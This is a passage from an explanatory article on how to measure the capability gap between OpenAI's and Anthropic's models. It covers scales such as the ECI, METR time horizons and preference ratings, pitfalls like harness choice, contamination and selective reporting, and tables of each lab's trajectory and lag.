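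More recent results show how badly a chart that joins the versions can mislead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on version 5 with 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Fable 5.2 scored about 16 points higher than Fable 5.1, which got 49 on version 5, but it would look slightly worse on a chart that used Fable 5.1's score of 66 on the older version.

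Artificial Analysis now has a separate index, the Progress Index, which is an IRT estimate designed to put models released years apart on one scale. On its *AI Trends* page, the company uses the Progress Index to chart progress and the Intelligence Index for current rankings. The website Globaia used the Intelligence Index for its chart of the AI race until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had new scores only for the newest models.

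### METR's time horizon: hours of human work

METR's time horizon is measured in the working time of a skilled person, the most intuitive unit of any of these scales. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long people take to do them. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task difficulty is based on human working time, not other models' results, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' scores.

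The scale covers a very wide range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's time horizon can also separate models that score almost the same on the ECI. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.97. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's is 320, so Opus 4.5 could handle tasks about 50% longer. The most likely reason is that the two scales cover different tasks. METR tests software work, at which Claude models are strong, whereas the ECI also includes mathematics, science and puzzles. A model that is better at long programming jobs and weaker elsewhere could score the same as a rival on the ECI and higher on METR's scale. Some of the difference may also be noise.

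At the ECI's launch, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, with a fit of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. This conversion works well for describing several years of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 25 ECI points apart, which predicts five doublings, and the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 3 hours, or about five and a half doublings. But the conversion is too rough for deciding which of two close rivals is ahead. The horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 differ by 0.58 of a doubling, which predicts a gap of about 3 ECI points, while the actual gap is 0.03.

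METR can no longer place the newest models accurately, because it needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee notes that the interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is about 19 ECI points by the rough conversion, while the interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is about 7 points wide.

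METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), the best model had reached 17 hours by April 2026. Time horizons are therefore useful for comparing the two labs from the first ChatGPT model to early 2026, but not for comparing the models they sell now. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can take over any 12 hours of a programmer's work. Lee points out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs often depend on other people and on goals that change along the way.

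### Votes, demands and prediction

Preference ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the public site LMArena, a user puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, turns these votes into a score for each model. In chess, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the stronger player wins, so a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1, close to CAISI's tripling.

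The judge can also be an AI model. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis used one in early 2026 to compare models' work on professional tasks, with GPT-5.2 rated 1,428 and Claude Opus 4.5 rated 1,399. Under the chess formula, these ratings mean GPT-5.2 would win about 54% of comparisons between the two.

These ratings measure which answer a judge prefers. This is useful for someone choosing a chatbot, but a judge can prefer a clear and confident answer that is wrong. Each rating list also has its own reference point. For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000. On another list it sets a DeepSeek model to 1,600, so a rating of 1,500 is a strong result on the first list and a weaker one on the second. To include AA-Briefcase in the Intelligence Index, Artificial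 Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points then adds 0.75 points to the index. Ratings can be compared over years if new models are still judged against old ones and the questions and the judges' standards stay much the same.

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a system from Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to rate what each question demands on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. It covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For most kinds of knowledge, level 3 is high school level and level 5 is graduate level or beyond. A model that scores 4 on a dimension should solve about half of the questions that demand level 4 on that dimension and no more than level 4 on any other.

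This scale suits comparisons over long periods because a model's score doesn't change when other models are added. It also gives a profile of each model, unlike the other scales, which give only a total. It can't yet be used to compare OpenAI and Anthropic, because the 21 models with published profiles include no Claude model, the test is all text, and none of the questions is rated above level 5, which the best models have already passed.

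OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare themselves by a more basic quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity is better. On OpenAI's own test text, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. OpenAI argues that exams become useless as models improve, while progress in prediction is likely to stay informative.

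This measure has serious gaps as a way to compare rivals. It describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and misses much of what later training adds. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so their figures per token aren't directly comparable. Unless Anthropic reports results on the same text, we can only use the measure to compare OpenAI's models with its own earlier ones.

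### How far the scales agree

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built another latent scale to study AI prices. The scale uses a different formula from the ECI's and covers 782 models, with 4,605 benchmark scores. The rank correlation between the two scales is 0.930 over the 504 models they share, where 1 would mean the same order.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch AI's database, so the two methods were applied to much the same data rather than to separate sets of tests. Newer models are also usually better, so even a crude measure will put hundreds of them in roughly the right order. Release date alone has a rank correlation of 0.880 with Zhu's scale. Zhu acknowledges that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such a check. Agreement with LMArena's preference ranking is weaker, at 0.700 over 69 models.

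In a stricter check, Zhu fitted a separate IRT model to the question-level records of each of five benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings of AI models with the ranking on the overall scale. The median correlation was only 0.728, and the correlation for chess puzzles was 0.098, or almost no relation. A model's general score can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on a particular kind of problem, though some disagreement is natural because one benchmark tests a narrower skill than 64 do together.

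Two scales can also rank models in almost the same order but space them differently. Zhu's scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it changed the spacing enough to alter Zhu's main result. Ignoring measurement error in the capability estimates, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year with all ten benchmarks and by about 32% without the six. When Zhu accounted for measurement error using the method chosen in advance, the difference between the two rates was smaller and could have been due to chance.

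This matters for rival labs because a point gap is a distance. Two scales that rank hundreds of models almost identically can still disagree about whether one lab's lead is 3 points or 6, and, as the versions of the Intelligence Index show, about which lab has the lead. The choice of scale should therefore follow from the question:

| Question | Suitable scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose best model is more capable in general? | ECI | Reduces each model to one number |
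| How has the gap between the labs changed over several years? | ECI, with all scores from one edition; or the Progress Index | New data can change old scores |
| Who leads today on a set mix of office, coding, science and knowledge tasks? | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, within one version | Depends on the weights and the current tests |
| How much better are one model's odds on a given task, with one examiner running every test? | CAISI's scale | Few models; assumes equally sharp questions |
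| How long a software task can each lab's model complete? | METR's time horizon | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Whose answers do people prefer? | Preference ratings | Preferred answers can be wrong |
| Which abilities is a model strong or weak in? | ADeLe | No published profiles for Claude models |

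## Checking that the labs were tested on equal terms

All of these scales are built from test scores, so if one lab's scores are too high because of how someone chose or ran the tests, the scale will overstate that lab's capability. Four things need checking: who ran each test, which settings they used, whether the test still works, and how many tests each model took.

### Who ran the test

Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only their better results. To limit the effect, it adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome. Of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and takes 14 from developers' reports. Nearly all of those 14 are older, saturated tests, such as MMLU and WinoGrande. Selective reporting is therefore a bigger risk for the early part of a lab's trajectory than for its latest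 models. (An outside leaderboard isn't always neutral, though. GDPval, a set of professional tasks, is OpenAI's own benchmark.)

The fit skips missing scores. This does no harm if the reason a score is missing has nothing to do with how well the model did. Suppose two labs have equally good models that would get identical scores on four tests, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Lab X publishes everything, and Lab Y publishes its two best results:

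| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X's model | 60% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 50% | 150 |
| Lab Y's model | 60% | 55% | not published | not published | 57.5% | 153 |

Lab Y gains a 3-point lead by leaving out two results. With fewer scores, its interval would be wider than Lab X's, but it would be centred on the wrong value. If an independent tester ran Lab Y's model on Test 4 and got 40%, the lead would shrink to about 0.7 points, so even a few independent runs help a lot.

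The scores that labs publish seem to be only slightly inflated. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), an unreviewed analysis, reports that labs overstate their results by about 1.1 percentage points on average, based on 180 pairs of scores. If every lab did this equally, the gap between two labs would barely change. But the figure is an average over all labs, so OpenAI and Anthropic may overstate their scores by different amounts, and it can't include tests that a lab ran and never published.

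Labs also differ widely in how many results they publish. Donahue counts 26 benchmark results that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 and only five that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day. On Donahue's scale, which uses the labs' own figures, Opus 4.6 leads by 177.0 to 173.8. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which uses different units, GPT-5.3-Codex leads by 156.2 to 155.0. Someone who used only the labs' own reports would therefore have named a different leader than Epoch's table does, but both leads are small, so neither ranking is secure.

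Honest testers can get different scores for the same model on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it couldn't find the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that blind guessing counts as zero, which turns 65% and 55% into 53% and 40%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap changes the model's estimated capability by about 5 points if no other results are available.

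A lab's figures for its rivals need the same caution. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic, so the cause may have been haste rather than bias, but a reader who copied an early version of the table would have got the gap between the two labs' models wrong.

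### Which settings

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It can matter more than the choice of model. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

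| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of losing them. With them, effort hardly matters, and the best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

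In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already argued that the standard set-up was unfair to its models. OpenAI explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

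François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. He also acknowledged that using different settings for different companies may make the comparison unequal, but he accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

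Both harnesses can support a fair comparison. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, which may suit one lab's training better than another's. A harness with each provider's own features compares the systems that customers could build. But nobody should compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

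The claim that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% has the same fault and two more. Sol's score came from the public games, which seem easier, since with the official harness Sol got 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also explains that a short testing window left time to run Opus 5 only at high effort, while Sol ran at maximum effort.

Effort also affects the comparison between Opus 5 and Astra. On the standard harness, Astra's best score is about 32 percentage points above Opus 5's, but at high effort its lead is about 25. With a richer harness, Astra may have no lead. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 on 25 games, using a harness that let the model search its records and write its own programs. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ARC Prize's adapter run of Astra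 didn't use the same tools or games. Still, it suggests that the standard harness accounts for much of Opus 5's low score. None of this affects the ECI, which uses only the two earlier ARC-AGI tests.

Reasoning effort alone can change which of two closely matched models scores higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings and got scores from 58 to 66 on its Intelligence Index, with the top setting using 11 times as many output tokens as the bottom one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 at maximum effort, which puts it 5 points behind Fable 5.1 at full effort but 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 at low effort. Using settings with the same name isn't enough to make the comparison equal, because Sol at medium effort used about as many tokens as Fable 5.1 at low.

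To deal with this, Epoch AI follows Ho and colleagues and takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, across effort settings and hosting companies. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date. Using the highest score is sensible for measuring what a lab's model can do at its best, but it gives full credit for any gain, whatever the cost. Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest effort setting, for $2.72 per task, and 66 at its highest, for $3.76.

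Taking the best result also favors models with more attempts. Suppose a model is equally good at every setting and each test run has a random error of about 2 percentage points. The best of two runs will be about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of five about 2.3. A lab that offers more settings therefore gets a small advantage from luck. The best results on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, so a model's ECI can reflect a combination of settings that no customer uses at one time.

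Testers can remove most of these differences by running both labs' models themselves. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that both models ran on Epoch AI's standard harness at maximum effort, where Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. But a shared harness can change over time. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes, so scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable unless the tester reruns the older models.

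Even with the same harness, another model may have given some of the answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic screened requests to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects such as biology and hacking, and either refused the flagged requests or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures only Fable 5's scientific ability, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second mostly reflects how often the safeguards were triggered.

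### Whether the test still works

A model's training text may include a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit what three other models had memorized about the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce a task's original solution or exact details of its wording. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the material, but the audit doesn't give a contamination rate for each lab, so nobody can use it to correct the gap between the labs' scores.

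The audit also found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI had engineers review. These were chosen from the full 500 because OpenAI's model o3 often failed them. For example, one task's hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. A model trained on the original solution can produce that name, so contamination helps most on these faulty tasks.

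The faults also make very high scores suspicious. About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Donahue lists a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have inferred what the hidden tests required from the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the solutions during training. GPT-5.2 raised the same doubt by solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

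OpenAI had an interest in retiring the benchmark, since Anthropic's best score on it was slightly higher than its own (80.9% to 80.0% in Donahue's data). But the audit also counted against OpenAI's own model, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it remains in the ECI.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation within months. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review backed by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some faults made good solutions fail and others let incomplete ones pass, so broken tasks can lower or raise a score. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found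 that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A tester who knows a test's error rate can adjust for it. The original FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, so Epoch AI rescales those scores to make the highest achievable score 100%. A raw score of 30% on Tier 4, for example, becomes 50%. This rescaling assumes that models get no credit on faulty problems, which would be badly wrong for the coding tests. The original and corrected versions are listed separately, but when a model has scores on both, the fit uses only the corrected score, so the same skill isn't counted twice.

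Private questions are the usual remedy for contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on sets of tasks it hasn't published. OpenAI also favours privately written tests. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see, and testing a model on a company's servers means sending the questions there. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its private tasks, which left a gap in the data. When Astra launched, Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result to compare it with, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out.

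### How many tests each model took

Epoch AI stopped testing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the model's 90% interval ran from 156 to 169. GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time, scores 161.7 in the September table, well inside that range. The June results were therefore consistent with either company having a clear lead. By September, Fable 5's interval had narrowed to between 159.3 and 165.8.

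Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many equally informative tests, because the width shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose each test has a standard error of 5 points, about the same as for a score of 50% on WeirdML in the earlier example. Four tests then give a 90% interval of about 4 points either way, and sixteen give about 2. If a new model leads a rival by 3 points and the rival has sixteen results, the probability that the new model is really better is about 86% if the new model has four results and about 95% if it has sixteen.

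A new leader tends to have few informative results when it makes the news. Leaderboard operators take time to test it, and on many of the tests it has taken, it scores too close to 100% to reveal much. Donahue recounts that Anthropic gave this reason for the large error bars on Claude Mythos Preview in its internal index. First estimates that set a record are also more likely to be too high than too low, because a model that was underestimated at first wouldn't have made the headlines.

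The interval can also be asymmetrical. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 in Epoch AI's table, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The model had few results, and they couldn't rule out a capability more than 7 points above that of the best model at the time, which almost nobody would have believed.

### A checklist

Before treating a gap between two labs as real:

1. Find out who ran each score. Prefer testers who publish every result, and don't rely on a lab's figures for its rival.
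2. List the tests that both models took, and see whether the order changes when you use only those.
3. Check that both scores come from the same version of the test, the same set of questions and the same kind of harness.
4. Compare the effort settings by tokens or cost. If you use each model's best result, record what it cost.
5. Find out whether refusals counted as failures and whether another model answered any questions.
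6. Look for audits of the test. Refit the scale without any benchmark that has serious faults or contamination, and see how far the gap moves.
7. Count each model's scores between 10% and 90%. If the newer model has only a handful, wait for more before naming a leader.

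## Drawing each lab's trajectory and measuring the gap

Once the scores are checked, a lab's trajectory can be drawn by sorting its models by release date and keeping each one that scores higher than all the lab's earlier models. The trajectories here use the ECI table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, which scores 42 OpenAI models and 23 Anthropic models in a single edition of the index. Newer models have scores only from later editions, so they appear separately at the end.

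### Which models and dates to use

Charting each lab's best score to date, rather than every release, keeps small, cheap models from making a lab look less capable than it is. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 143.56, and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.93. Comparing only these two models would put OpenAI 12 points behind, even though it also had GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.71.

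That rule slightly favours a lab with several models of about the same quality, for the same reason that taking the best of several test runs inflates a score. In the autumn of 2025, for example, OpenAI had three models within 0.7 points of each other.

Joining the releases with sloping lines would also mislead. A straight line from OpenAI's o1 (142.67) to o3 (147.06) would put the company at about 144.9 in mid-February 2025, when its best released model was still o1.

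OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more computation per answer and cost more. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5, while GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 above GPT-5. The Pro versions belong in a comparison of the best each lab can offer, so the figures here include them unless stated otherwise. For someone who cares about price, comparing models at a similar cost per task would be fairer than leaving out the Pro versions, which would handicap only OpenAI.

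A lab's trajectory also depends on whether its models are dated by announcement or release. If a lab announces a model three months before customers can use it, using the announcement date credits the lab with the higher score three months earlier. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, three months of progress is about 3.5 points. Release dates are safer because outsiders can't test a model before release.

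Even a released model can become unavailable. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and then suspended access to it after a US government directive, as ProPakistani reported. Anthropic's trajectory stays at Fable 5's score because it records what the lab has achieved. But during the suspension, the best Anthropic model customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, which put OpenAI 4 points ahead.

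### The two trajectories

Each row of this table is a model that beat its lab's previous best. The last column gives OpenAI's lead over Anthropic after the release, with a minus sign when Anthropic was ahead.

| Release date | Model | Lab | ECI | 90% interval | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | 119.51 | 113.4–123.8 | 6.7 |
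| 9 Aug 2023 | Claude Instant | Anthropic | 121.07 | 114.5–123.8 | 5.1 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 | −0.3 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 124.2–130.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | anchor | −1.2 |
| 6 Aug 2024 | GPT-4o (August) | OpenAI | 129.05 | 124.1–130.7 | −1.0 |
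| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Anthropic | 134.29 | 129.9–138.7 | 2.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 | 8.4 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.80 | 139.7–143.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 | 5.3 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 143.02 | 140.9–144.5 | 4.0 |
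| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 144.44 | 142.3–146.2 | 3.1 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | anchor | 5.6 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 146.93 | 145.2–148.3 | 3.1 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 3.4 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.97 | 148.0–152.7 | 0.3 |
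| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 (after both releases) |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 154.98 | 153.3–156.6 | 1.2 (after both releases) |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 3.6 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 155.93 | 154.1–157.7 | 2.6 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.8 |
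| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.73 | 155.6–159.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | −0.8 |

Each lab has 14 rows, although OpenAI released nearly twice as many models. Neither lab set a new record between 9 June and 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.06 in July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 161.59, each just short of its lab's record.

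### The gap in points

The gap widens when OpenAI releases a better model and narrows when Anthropic does, so its size depends heavily on the date chosen. In almost any half-year, someone could pick a date to show that OpenAI is far ahead or that the labs are level. OpenAI led by 8.4 points on 17 December 2024 and by 0.9 ten weeks later. It led by 5.6 on 7 August 2025, by 0.3 on 24 November, and by 5.8 on 23 April 2026. By 9 June it was 0.8 points behind.

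A time-weighted average is harder to manipulate. Multiply each gap by the number of days it lasted, add up the results, and divide by the total number of days:

average gap = Σ (gap × days it lasted) / total days

The gap of 8.4 points lasted 69 days, and the gap of 0.9 points lasted 51. Over the 539 days from 17 December 2024 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI led by an average of 4.4 points, or about 3.8 months of progress at 14 points a year. It was more than 3 points ahead on about four-fifths of those days and less than 1 point ahead on about an eighth.

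The average is how much better a model someone would have had, on average, by always using OpenAI's best release instead of Anthropic's.

The average still depends on the start and end dates, and these dates favor OpenAI. The period starts on the day of OpenAI's largest lead in the table and ends as soon as Anthropic overtakes it. Starting ten weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lowers the average to 3.8 points. Over the whole span from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 1 September 2026, the average is 3.0 points.

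Leaving out the Pro versions also lowers the average for the original 539 days from 4.4 points to 3.7. Most of the drop occurs at the end, between 11 December 2025 and 9 June 2026, when OpenAI's average lead is 4.1 points with the Pro versions and 2.2 without them. Excluding them also increases the lead that Fable 5 gives Anthropic from 0.8 points to 3.8. OpenAI is ahead for most of the period under either rule, but much of its recent lead comes from its most expensive models.

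### The gap in time

A simple way to calculate the time lag is to count the days from an OpenAI model's release until Anthropic releases a model that scores at least as high. This method works poorly for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days later and scored 149.97, just 0.03 points below GPT-5. The lag is therefore measured to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 182 days after GPT-5, so a difference far too small to measure adds 73 days.

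This happens often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed o3's score by 0.13, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.09. One remedy is a tolerance: count Anthropic as having caught up once it is within 1 point. The two rules give these results for every record that OpenAI set from o1 onwards:

| OpenAI model | First Claude model to match or beat it | Days | First Claude model within 1 point | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
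| o1 | Opus 4 | 156 | 3.7 Sonnet | 69 |
| o3 | Opus 4.5 | 222 | Sonnet 4.5 | 166 |
| o3-pro | Opus 4.5 | 167 | Sonnet 4.5 | 111 |
| GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | 182 | Opus 4.5 | 109 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Opus 4.6 | 121 | Opus 4.5 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Opus 4.7 | 126 | Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.8 | 112 | Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Fable 5 | 96 | Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Fable 5 | 47 | Fable 5 | 47 |

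The median lag is 126 days under the strict rule and 70 days with the tolerance. The tolerance favours the lab that is behind, because it ignores a real difference of up to one point. One point takes only about 26 days at the recent pace, so this can't explain the whole 56-day reduction. The rest comes from the spacing of releases, because a lab whose model just misses a threshold has to wait for its next model to reach it.

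A fitted trend avoids thresholds. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. (Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.) The line rises by about 14 points a year. A model's lag is the time between the date the line reached its score and the date the model was released. The line reached Opus 4.5's score of 149.97 in early August 2025, so the model was about 3.7 months behind the trend when it came out. Changing its score by 0.03 points would move this result by less than a day.

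The same calculation works for a lab on any day, using its best model so far. Between releases the lab falls behind the trend by one month every month, and a better model brings it back up. From 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, the positions of the three labs that set records were:

| Lab | Best position | Worst position | On 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.4 months ahead (December 2024) | 4.0 months behind (December 2025) | 0.2 months behind |
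| Anthropic | 0.4 months ahead (June 2026) | 8.0 months behind (February 2025) | 0.4 months ahead |
| Google | 0.4 months behind (March 2025) | 9.0 months behind (September 2024) | 6.2 months behind |

On the last of those dates, Meta and xAI were each about 8 months behind the trend, and the Chinese company DeepSeek was nearly 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 9 months behind when it came out in April. CAISI put the same model about 8 months behind on its own scale, so two scales built from different tests roughly agree.

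Each lab was furthest behind just before one of its own releases. Anthropic was 8 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.6 months behind just after, so two articles written a day apart could have reported very different delays.

However, the trend is based on 13 models, ten of them made by OpenAI, so it largely follows OpenAI's own trajectory and isn't a neutral standard. Comparing a lab with the trend also shows its distance from an average rather than from its rival. On 5 February 2026, both labs were behind the trend, Anthropic by 1.8 months and OpenAI by 0.8.

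The simple rules and the average gap give estimates of roughly two to four months for Anthropic's lag behind the other lab in this period. The tolerance works best for comparing a single pair of models, because it still refers to actual releases. The trend is better for following a lab from month to month.

### How likely one lab is to be ahead

Fable 5 scores 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71. Their 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so readers would want to know the probability that Fable 5 is actually more capable.

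A rough calculation treats each error as independent and bell-shaped. A 90% interval is then 3.29 standard errors wide, which gives a standard error of about 1.95 points for Fable 5 and 1.80 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The standard error of the difference is:

√(1.95² + 1.80²) ≈ 2.66

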